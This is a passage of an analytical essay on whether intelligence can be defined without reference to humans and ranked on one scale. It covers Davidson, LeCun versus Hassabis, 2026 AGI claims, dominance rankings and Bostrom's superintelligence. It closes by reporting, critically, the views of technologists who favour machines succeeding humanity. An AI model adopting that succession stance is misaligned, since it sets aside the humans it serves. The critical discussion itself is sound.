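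Turing may not have wanted to define intelligence without reference to people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" in 1948 and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. On one reading, a machine thinks if we respond to it as a thinker when we play the imitation game. Intelligence would then be like being funny, which requires an audience, and a human-independent definition would leave out something essential. But the audience need not be human. If Martians played the game with the same machine and reacted differently, this view gives no reason to prefer our reaction to theirs.

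### Could a mind be wholly beyond us?

French's islanders could see that a helicopter was in the air, but one can imagine a mind so foreign that we would find no sign of it. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of this idea. He was writing about languages that nobody could translate into ours, and he thought that having a set of concepts goes together with having a language.

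Suppose we meet creatures that make complicated noises. To treat the noises as speech, we have to work out what the creatures mean and what they believe at the same time, using only what they utter and when. We have to start by assuming that they are right about most things around them, since otherwise any noise could mean anything. Davidson gives a small-scale example in which a companion sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats. If his eyesight is good, we decide that he uses "yawl" differently from us, not that he has strange beliefs about what he sees. If we could never translate the creatures' noises, we would have no reason to think that they were speaking.

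The argument so far concerns evidence, so a believer in alien concepts can still say that the creatures speak a language full of truths we can't translate. Davidson replies that we don't know what "true" would mean in such a language. We explain what makes "Schnee ist weiss" true by translating it and saying that snow is white, and he thinks we have no other way to understand truth in another language.

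Thomas Nagel answered in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which everyone permanently has a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand general relativity, even if someone explained it to them. A nine-year-old Davidson could argue that truths beyond their understanding make no sense, and he would be wrong. We may be to some other kind of mind as nine-year-olds are to adults. Davidson could reply that we share a great deal with nine-year-olds and can translate most of what they say. That is a fair defence of his claim about *wholly* uninterpretable minds, but it leaves room for minds that we could understand only in part.

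Even if Davidson is right about language, his argument limits what intelligence can be only if intelligence requires concepts and beliefs. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require them, because an agent's score depends only on its rewards. Where nobody has specified a reward, an observer has to work out the system's goal. If we couldn't connect its behaviour with any goal, we would have no grounds for calling it intelligent, but it might still be intelligent. Davidson's argument therefore supports a limit on the intelligence we could recognise much better than a limit on the intelligence that could exist.

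Machines that learn from human text are nowhere near this limit. We are more likely to encounter machines that we partly understand. For example, a machine might prove a theorem that we can state, using steps that no mathematician can follow. That would be good evidence of its intelligence, because we understand the theorem and a computer can check the steps.

### Criteria for any species

If recognition is the practical problem, it would help to know what to look for in a creature or machine quite unlike us. Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes a set of signs. He wants a notion of intelligence that doesn't favour one species, or evolved systems over artificial ones, or one kind of mechanism. It should also stay close to scientific usage and explain something that the words "cognition" and "rationality" don't. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour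 is often enough:

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate given the goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in response to earlier experience.

The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves rationally but lacked generality. Bacteria and plants might qualify if researchers found that they met all four conditions, though Coelho Mollo doesn't want to weaken the conditions to include them. Block's machine doesn't worry him because his conditions are closer to a list of symptoms than a definition, and doctors can rely on such a list even if a rare case would fool them.

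The criteria mention no human level or human task, so they depend less on us than the commentary's definition does. However, researchers who accept all four could still disagree about the same machine, because somebody has to judge what "appropriate" and "plausibly" mean in each case. For an animal, biologists can appeal to feeding, mating and staying alive, but a language model has no such obvious purposes. If its goal is to give good answers, it can behave appropriately in many circumstances, and so could the Oracle of Delphi. If it has no goal of its own, it fails the third criterion however good its answers are. The fourth also depends on the period we consider, since a model may adapt within one conversation and retain nothing for the next.

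### "AGI has arrived"

Two industry leaders also made the claim in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). He said elsewhere, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days later. He had said so before, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

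The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) agrees that neither man named a definition or a test. The society, an association of AGI researchers, therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It reached no overall verdict, because the field has no generally accepted test and nobody has tried Astra on some of the proposed ones. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

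Some of the listed tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Chen and his co-authors would presumably say this tests motor control more than intelligence, but a critic who takes "almost all" human tasks literally would require a machine to pass it. The society also lists a test by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who set ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test".

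Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. This is much closer to the commentary's third level of evidence than any evidence available in February. But an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. As the AGI Society points out, a single system can't necessarily do everything that several systems have done between them.

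A contributor to Leiter Reports had raised a similar difficulty in February, asking what exactly is being called intelligent when people say a language model is. It could be one conversation, one model, or a whole series of models. People are easy to tell apart because they have separate bodies, but someone has to decide what counts as a single software system. A single model may have gaps that a company's collection of models and memory tools would fill, so the collection could count as generally intelligent even if none of its parts did.

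## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether humans are general

Chen and his co-authors treated people as a clear case of general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody has it. Yann LeCun, who holds that view, said on a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving his research post at Meta, that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase is a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, arguing that playing it well means exploring a huge tree of moves and replies, which people don't have enough memory to do.

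Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747.

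The two men were arguing about at least three different claims:

- people are better than anything else at every task;
- people could learn anything computable if they had unlimited time and memory;
- people can learn an unusually wide range of things with the time and memory they actually have.

Chess shows that people aren't best at everything, and nobody in this dispute thinks they are. Hassabis appealed to what a brain could learn if it had no limits. But his remarks about chess and aircraft are better evidence that people have broad abilities within their limits, which is what most of us mean when we call them generally intelligent.

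### Carlsen, blind spots and a circle

LeCun set out his side more fully in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They consider two reasons for calling people general, that an average educated adult can do many kinds of thing and that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They answer that evolution fitted us for the problems of survival, and that we adapt well only to problems of that sort. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Since a program that plays far better isn't particularly hard to write, they conclude that he is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards.

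Measuring Carlsen against a chess program still compares him with another player. Perfect play would be an objective standard, but the programs may fall short of that too. The example also concerns how well someone plays, not how many things they can learn. Someone who plays chess, speaks three languages and repairs bicycles, none of them brilliantly, has a breadth that no chess program has.

LeCun and his co-authors think people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its roughly one million fibres in a random order. Every signal would still reach the brain, but points side by side in the world would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see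 as well as other people. He also suggested that the molecules in a gas might move in strongly structured ways that we aren't equipped to notice, because we perceive only heat and pressure.

If he is right about the child, the visual cortex is specialised, but the whole person may be less so. A person could write a program that works out the original order from enough scrambled images, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. People have also discovered many of their blind spots, including echolocation, which the paper mentions. There may be others that nobody can ever discover, but nobody can say how many, so we can't use them to judge how narrow we are.

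The paper's charge of circularity is harder to answer. According to the paper, researchers define generality by what humans can do and then present humanity as the model of it. Hassabis has done something like this. The paper quotes him defining AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a definition humans couldn't fail to meet. His reply to LeCun avoids the circularity, because one can define computability without mentioning human abilities.

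### What Turing's sense of "universal" includes

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine does, given a description of it. Turing arrived at the idea of these machines by thinking about a person calculating on paper, and a patient person can carry out any program by hand. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. The clerk would take 19 years, without sleeping, to do one second of the program's work, but would eventually choose the same move.

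With unlimited time and paper, people are universal in Turing's sense, but so are some very simple systems. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of cells, each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless those two and the left-hand neighbour are all on. Matthew Cook proved that an endless row of such cells can run any program if it starts in the right pattern. The IBM computer behind Deep Blue was also universal, given enough memory, because programmers could have loaded any other program into it. Universality in Turing's sense therefore can't explain why a person is more general than a chess computer.

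Hassabis could reply that he was talking about learning, whereas Rule 110 does nothing useful until somebody supplies a program. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that no program can learn everything computable. For any program P that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run P at each step and output the bit that P considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, and P gets every bit wrong. If a brain works like a computer program, as Hassabis suggests, there is also a computable sequence that it would always predict wrongly.

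A predictor with more time and memory could learn the sequence that defeats P, though another sequence would defeat the new predictor. Hassabis may therefore have meant that for each computable pattern, some amount of time and memory would be enough. That is true even of some very crude learners, so it tells us little about a system's intelligence. For example, a short program could try every program up to a certain length and running time, then predict with the shortest one that fits the data. It would learn any given computable sequence if those limits were large enough, but it might need longer than the age of the universe to learn something a child learns in an afternoon.

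### Counting the functions

LeCun and his co-authors similarly argue that even if brains are approximately universal in Turing's sense, finite memory, time and attention leave us able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". The fraction can be tiny even for problems involving just ten on-off switches, which have 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. A yes-or-no function assigns yes or no to each setting, so there are 2^1024 such functions, a number with 309 digits. A learner with 100 bits of adjustable memory has at most 2^100 possible states, so it can represent no more than one in 2^924 of those functions.

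A memory of 1,024 bits could represent any one of these functions by storing an answer for each setting. But every extra switch doubles the memory required, and a hundred switches would need about 10^30 bits. LeCun's example was the optic nerve, which has a million fibres. He put the number of yes-or-no functions at 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of possible input patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which strengthens his case. No physical learner could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

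The same is true of mice, people and any machine anyone will ever build, so it doesn't show that they are all equally narrow. On ten switches, a learner with 10 bits of memory and one with 100 bits both cover a share of the functions that rounds to zero, but the second can cover 2^90 (about 10^27) times as many. LeCun seemed to allow for such differences in the earlier interview, when he began to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something else, but the interviewer interrupted before he finished the comparison.

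Counting functions is a poor way to measure generality. By this measure, no learner on ten switches is more general than a blank table with 1,024 entries. The table can store any function, but it provides no basis for predicting the answer for a setting it hasn't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly point out that even histograms can approximate any function, though people often explain the success of neural networks with a theorem that these networks can do so. Most of the 2^1024 functions also have no pattern, so a learner loses little if it can't represent them. It matters much more how well the learner can get from a few examples to the right answer when there is a pattern.

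### Generality as a matter of degree

LeCun's argument is strongest against people who think a system is either general or not. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the concept as a matter of degree. It grants that people can't learn everything and can't match the best chess programs within the time limits of a game. But it treats people as more general than Deep Blue, which couldn't even play draughts, let alone drive to a shop for milk or discover the laws of gravity. AlphaGo falls in between, because a variant of its algorithm also beat earlier records in chess and did very well at Atari video games.

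This comparison avoids the circularity LeCun points out because it treats humans as one of the things compared, not as the standard. The examples favour us, since buying milk and studying gravity are human activities. But Deep Blue couldn't navigate like a migrating bird or hunt like a bat either, so choosing tasks from other species wouldn't help it. It would rank above humans only if chess were given nearly all the weight.

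If Anyone Builds It also compares people with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but people have gone faster and deeper than either in machines they designed. This is better evidence about human societies than about one brain, since nobody builds an aeroplane from scratch alone. And if aeroplanes count, chess programs should too, in which case people can play chess superbly after all. LeCun's example works only if we consider what a person can do unaided.

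The website suggests judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In its example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited, avoid traffic, or even design the streets of another town. The website says that no mature theory explains what makes some learning more like Beth's, and that nobody can yet say precisely how to measure a range of environments. This approach can therefore rank people above Deep Blue, but it can't rank two systems that are both fairly broad.

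Wang treats limits differently, defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when its experience doesn't settle what to do, and insufficient resources when it can't consider every possibility in time. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang cites a psychology textbook that explains much intelligent behaviour as a way of "coping with too little information and too many possibilities". He thinks most of our mental faculties would never have developed if human minds had always had enough knowledge and resources.

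LeCun treats the limits of human memory and attention as evidence that humans aren't general, while Hassabis imagines humans without them. For Wang, intelligence consists of coping with these limits. Carlsen choosing a move with limited memory and time is a good example, provided that he learned to play from experience. A machine with enough time to check every possible game would need very little intelligence. Like Carlsen, Deep Blue couldn't check every game, but it wasn't intelligent in Wang's sense if all its skill came from its programmers.

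Wang's definition also doesn't depend on humans. He asks how we would recognise an intelligent alien, which would have no reason to share our abilities, and argues that we should check whether it can adapt to a new environment rather than whether it can solve the problems we solve. But the definition doesn't measure how general a system is. A dog that learns that a bell means food is adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and so is a physicist. To compare them, the definition would also have to include the range of situations each can adapt to and how quickly each adapts.

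### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with a concept they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They measure SAI by how fast the system learns new tasks. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they refuse to call SAI general and reject his view that researchers should measure progress against humans.

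They argue that a definition should set a feasible goal, be consistent and allow people to measure progress, and that each existing definition fails in some way. They think Chollet's is inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. But that isn't a contradiction if generality comes in degrees. They call universal intelligence infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That would be a good objection if the goal were a perfect score, but a scale can be useful even if no system can reach the top of it.

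They also think that specialized systems will outperform general ones. A system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them. They therefore think people should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry. This argument assumes that the tasks have little in common. As the paper acknowledges, learning one task can help with another when they share a structure, just as Beth's map helps with every journey.

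Ebtekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a specialist can gain over a general learner when computing power is unlimited. Their ideal general learner favours short programs and can look up any information already available to it. If a specialist's code contains 1,000 bits of information about proteins that the general learner lacks, the general learner's total loss can exceed the specialist's by only about 1,000 bits, however much protein data they have to predict. One bit is the loss for giving a probability of a half to something that happens. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and the argument for specialisation is about time and energy, which the theorem leaves out.

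GPT-6 Astra has since provided some evidence about adaptation speed. The 2026 paper was pessimistic about language models that produce text one piece at a time, arguing that their errors accumulate. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step and could never correct one, it would complete 500 steps without error less than 1 per cent of the time. But a model can recover from mistakes it detects. Astra is a language model, and it learned to play the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, which is the kind of learning SAI is supposed to measure.

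SAI avoids the word "general" but is still defined by reference to humans. Humans set the level, because the system has to exceed them, and they supply many of the tasks. The definition also depends on humans through "utility", which the paper leaves undefined. It mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings, and says that the choice hardly affects its argument. But the choice determines which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn, and so how fast it appears to adapt. The paper's summary also limits the human tasks to "anything important that we can do", so somebody has to decide which human abilities matter.

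Dropping both the requirement to exceed people and the appeal to utility would remove people from the definition. That would leave the ability to adapt quickly to a wide range of tasks, which is very close to what many researchers already mean by general intelligence.

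## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

LeCun and his co-authors dropped the word "general" but kept "superhuman", which assumes that we can tell when a machine has passed us. This is easy enough for a single task such as chess. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), argues that intelligence as a whole involves a very large number of separate abilities, and that there is no right way to add them up.

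### The line from narrow AI to superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize what they call the linear model, which puts all intelligent beings in a single order, with narrow AI below human level and superintelligence above it. They find it in the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow programs to broaden gradually until they were as flexible as people. They also find it in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a machine that starts far below "the human baseline", reaches it, later equals all of humanity combined, and continues to improve. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had earlier listed five common fallacies about AI, including the assumption that there is a continuum from chess computers to people.

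Predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace, also rely on a single scale of intelligence, because there must be one quantity that increases.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that "human level" marks a definite point on a scale of intelligence. People considered mastery of chess a peak of human intellect until computers achieved it, then decided it wasn't enough. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, but nobody uses them as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more fundamentally to placing intelligence on a single scale.

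### Many abilities and no total

One definition of intelligence is "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information". The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This definition doesn't refer to humans. It resembles Legg and Hutter's but has no formula for combining results across goals and environments.

To rank intelligence on one scale, somebody would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test a system on all of them, and combine the scores, perhaps with a penalty for hopeless failure at something important. People could reasonably make each of these choices differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a system that scores 3.56 on one such scale, Model X, and very differently on another, Model Y, that is about as plausible. They use vision as an example. Picking out objects in a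 cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same total as solving word puzzles. A total that left it out would ignore a large part of what human minds do.

Having several dimensions doesn't always rule out a single measure. A rectangle has a length and a width, but its area combines them naturally if you want to know how much paint it needs. A particular purpose can also determine how much weight to give each dimension of intelligence. An airline could work out how much memory and foresight matter in scheduling flights, but it would then be measuring suitability for that job. Nobody has found a basis for choosing the weights for intelligence in general. Leike and Hutter's results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel here, because even Legg and Hutter's formula gives no ranking until somebody picks a reference machine.

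### Savants and strangers

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes large language models as "savant systems", which far exceed people in some ways and have serious deficits in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up answers and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of a savant because others have so often used it to stereotype them.

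Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches a normal human's. Many researchers expect strict AGI to come first and superintelligence soon after. Schneider thinks strict AGI may never arrive. To match a normal human, today's chatbots would have to become worse at what they do best, and designers have no reason to make them worse just to satisfy a definition. People waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence could therefore miss what is already happening.

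Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the terms *familiar* and *strange* intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, outwardly in what it does or inwardly in how it does it. Turing's test is a test of outward familiarity in conversation. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met, since it shares neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs. Because these terms refer explicitly to humans, "intelligence" itself can be defined without mentioning them. Using the terms also requires saying who "we" are, because a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking may be less familiar to a professor than a colleague's.

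We should expect a strange intelligence to make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program consistently mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see, though some critics take the mistakes as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor an excellent IQ score shows whether a machine has general intelligence.

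Chilson and Schwitzgebel sensibly conclude that a single egregious mistake doesn't prove a machine is nowhere near our level, but this conclusion doesn't depend on rejecting a single scale of intelligence. They suggest that such a mistake would be proof if intelligence had only one dimension. Yet Epoch AI's index puts models on one scale and still allows for mistakes. Even a model with a capability of 160 is expected to lose more than 4 per cent of the marks on the much easier ARC-AGI puzzles.

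A mistake can also tell us something about the successes. If a pupil gets every sum in the textbook right but can't do an easy one from outside it, we suspect that she has memorised the answers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, because they say only that errors prove little "on their own".

### Crane's objection

The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, rejects the scale for a different reason. He argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think and act intelligently or unintelligently, so intelligence isn't a hidden part of the mind that researchers could discover and build into a computer. When we call someone emotionally intelligent, we are judging how well she deals with people in a particular context, and she may still be poor at mathematics. Crane concludes that no scale could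 run from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, and so there is no such thing as superintelligence.

Klotz's "thick evaluation" is a similar idea, and Klotz and Crane may both be right that the word is evaluative. "Good cook" is evaluative too, and it still allows some clear comparisons. There is probably no hidden nature of good cooking, and it may be pointless to ask whether a great baker is a better cook than a great sushi chef, but someone who makes every dish better than her neighbour does is the better cook. Crane's premise therefore gives us a reason to doubt that everything can be ranked in one order, but some comparisons of intelligence may still be clear, because he accepts that there are facts about cognitive capacities and we can compare those.

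### Ranking without weights

We can apply dominance, which Leike and Hutter considered for environments, to a list of abilities. One system *dominates* another if it is worse at none of them and better at some. Suppose the list has three abilities:

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Machine A dominates the human. Its weighted average is 9 whatever weights we choose, and the human's is at most 6, so we can rank them without choosing weights.

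Machine B doesn't dominate the human, because it is worse at the third ability. B leads 7 to 5 when the three abilities are weighted equally, but the human leads 4.15 to 3.6 when the weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

The human ranks above B, though, only if the third ability counts for more than three-quarters of the total. If we think no reasonable weighting would give it that much, we can agree to rank B higher even if we disagree about the correct weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves reason this way when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

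Dominance also doesn't require the abilities to be measured in the same unit. If we multiply all the scores for the third ability by ten, the human's equally weighted average becomes 17 and B's becomes 16, so their order reverses, but A still dominates the human. This is an advantage because nobody knows how many points of memory are worth one point of spatial reasoning.

Dominance doesn't establish how much more intelligent A is. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, illustrates this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. IQ scores are also only a ranking. Brock relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller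 ones, and that psychologists had never established this for the attributes they claimed to measure.

Brock's objection applies to OpenAI head Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that exponential growth in intelligence requires a linear order, but it also requires equal steps on the scale. If the scale gave only an order, we could renumber it so that the same history showed linear growth.

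Dominance also explains how machines might surpass us without ever being like us, as Schneider suggests. Suppose a machine starts with scores of 9, 2 and 1, improves until it has B's scores, and eventually has A's. It never resembles the human. If the three abilities are weighted equally, it overtakes the human before it reaches B's scores, but if nearly all the weight is on the third ability, it does so afterwards. When it reached "human level" therefore depends on the weights, but once it has A's scores, it is ahead on any weighting. Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no human level for machines to pass, a machine could still become more intelligent than we are.

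### What superintelligence requires

Bostrom's 2014 book, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, defines superintelligence as any intellect whose abilities greatly exceed ours "in virtually all domains of interest". We can apply this definition one domain at a time, so it doesn't require an overall scale. Bostrom could give up the idea of a single line from the human baseline to superintelligence and keep the definition. So even if Crane is right that there is no scale, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is impossible.

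A machine's strangeness doesn't prevent the comparison either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that several accounts of machine intelligence compare systems with us in planning, learning or scientific ability, even while allowing that those systems may be radically unlike us.

The exact wording affects which machines qualify. In a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) required a machine to outperform the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". Wilks (2019) quotes a looser version that mentions only "many very general cognitive domains" and that Bostrom admits is vague. Machine B might meet the looser standard but fail the stricter one.

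Even the strict version has to allow for ties. *Superintelligent*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, points out that no machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because perfect play leads to a draw. The article therefore counts a machine as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either far better than all humans or as good as possible.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to be a savant than to outperform us at virtually everything. They expect us to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. But a different architecture only gives us reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, and a machine with a different pattern could still be better than us at everything. For example, it could score 9, 7 and 8 on three tests where we score 5, 6 and 4. Gaps in our favor can also close quickly,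 as the gap on the ARC-AGI-3 games did within months.

A machine might be able to give itself the abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three kinds of superintelligence. One thinks faster than we do, another combines many smaller minds, and a third thinks better. Each is best at different tasks, so none has to be better than the others at everything. Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually create the other two, and so could indirectly do the same things. By the same reasoning, a machine that was brilliant at AI research but weak elsewhere could build the abilities it lacked, unless the research required one of them.

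### Who draws up the list?

Dominance removes the need for weights, but somebody still has to decide which abilities to list. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, so the list can't include everything. Bostrom's definition can therefore be satisfied only because of the words "of interest", presumably meaning of interest to us. In 2009 he described intelligence as a collection of capacities that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention abilities that people lack, such as detecting electrical fields in water, and an animal's list would probably include some of them.

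The way we group abilities also affects the ranking. Suppose we average the second and third abilities in the table into one. Machine B then scores 9 and 6, the human scores 5 and 5, and B dominates, although neither has changed. Averaging gives the two abilities equal weight, which is enough to hide B's weakness.

A longer list makes such weaknesses harder to hide, but it also makes dominance rarer. Suppose that two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others. The chance that one of them is ahead on all the abilities is one in four with three abilities and one in 512 with ten. So a machine that was ahead of us on a long and varied list would be much more impressive than one ahead on three broad headings.

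Dominance can be defined without reference to humans, and a biologist could use it to compare two species of crow. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends on humans because it uses their performance as the level to exceed and, in practice, takes its list of domains from them too.

### When one number is good enough

In practice, abilities aren't independent. If they rise and fall together, one system will often be ahead of another on most of them, so a single number can be useful even if it isn't exact. This is the argument for the *g* factor in people and for Epoch AI's index of AI models.

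The number is more useful when the correlations are stronger. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of IQ tests, and scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. If we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the first test has a two in three chance of doing better on the second. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 86 per cent. An average over many tests is more reliable than one test, but it can still be a poor guide to a particular ability.

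These correlations also come from comparing people with people, or models with models. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends *g* as a measure of human differences but denies that we can extrapolate it to machines. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he compares *g* with a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system, but nobody could use the rating to design a supercar. Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could beat everyone at several parts of an IQ test. He is right that a high score means less for a program than for a person, as McCarthy's example of digit span showed.

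In his reply, Aaronson asks what happens when machines can do "everything important that we can do, much better than we can". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it doesn't rely on *g*, because it makes sense whether or not the abilities correlate. Pinker objected that driving alone had proved far harder to automate than he expected, and that success at one task had come from engineering aimed at that task. This argument has weakened since 2022, because a single language model can now do advanced mathematics, operate a computer and learn unfamiliar games. It also concerns whether anyone will build such a machine, which we can only argue about if we know what it would mean for a machine to surpass us.

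## Arguments that more capable machines should succeed humanity

Even if a machine surpassed us in every ability we care about, it wouldn't follow that it should take our place. A burglar may be cleverer than the family he robs, but that doesn't give him a better claim to their house. Few people who think succession would be justified rely on intelligence alone. Most add a premise about what is valuable, though they disagree about which one.

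### Who holds the view

The idea is much older than language models. Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1987 that machines would outgrow us and that we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". The word "descendants" suggests one possible premise, that children should inherit from their parents. But parents leave their property to their children because they are going to die anyway, so this premise doesn't give humanity a reason to die out when it builds more capable machines.

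The press took up the subject in 2025. David A. Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay about Sutton, called some technologists who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on Price's essay. "Secretly" is the wrong word for people like Sutton, who explain their views in public talks. *Wired* covered a symposium on the end of humanity that drew about 100 guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, according to an excerpt on the Center for Genetics and Society's website.

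Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, 2026) describes a similar event in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though their attendance isn't evidence that they agreed. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

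In November 2026, Teslo wrote that she didn't think the view was common even in San Francisco, where she had just moved. But she noted that Elon Musk, who once opposed it, had described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

### Shiller's argument from better lives

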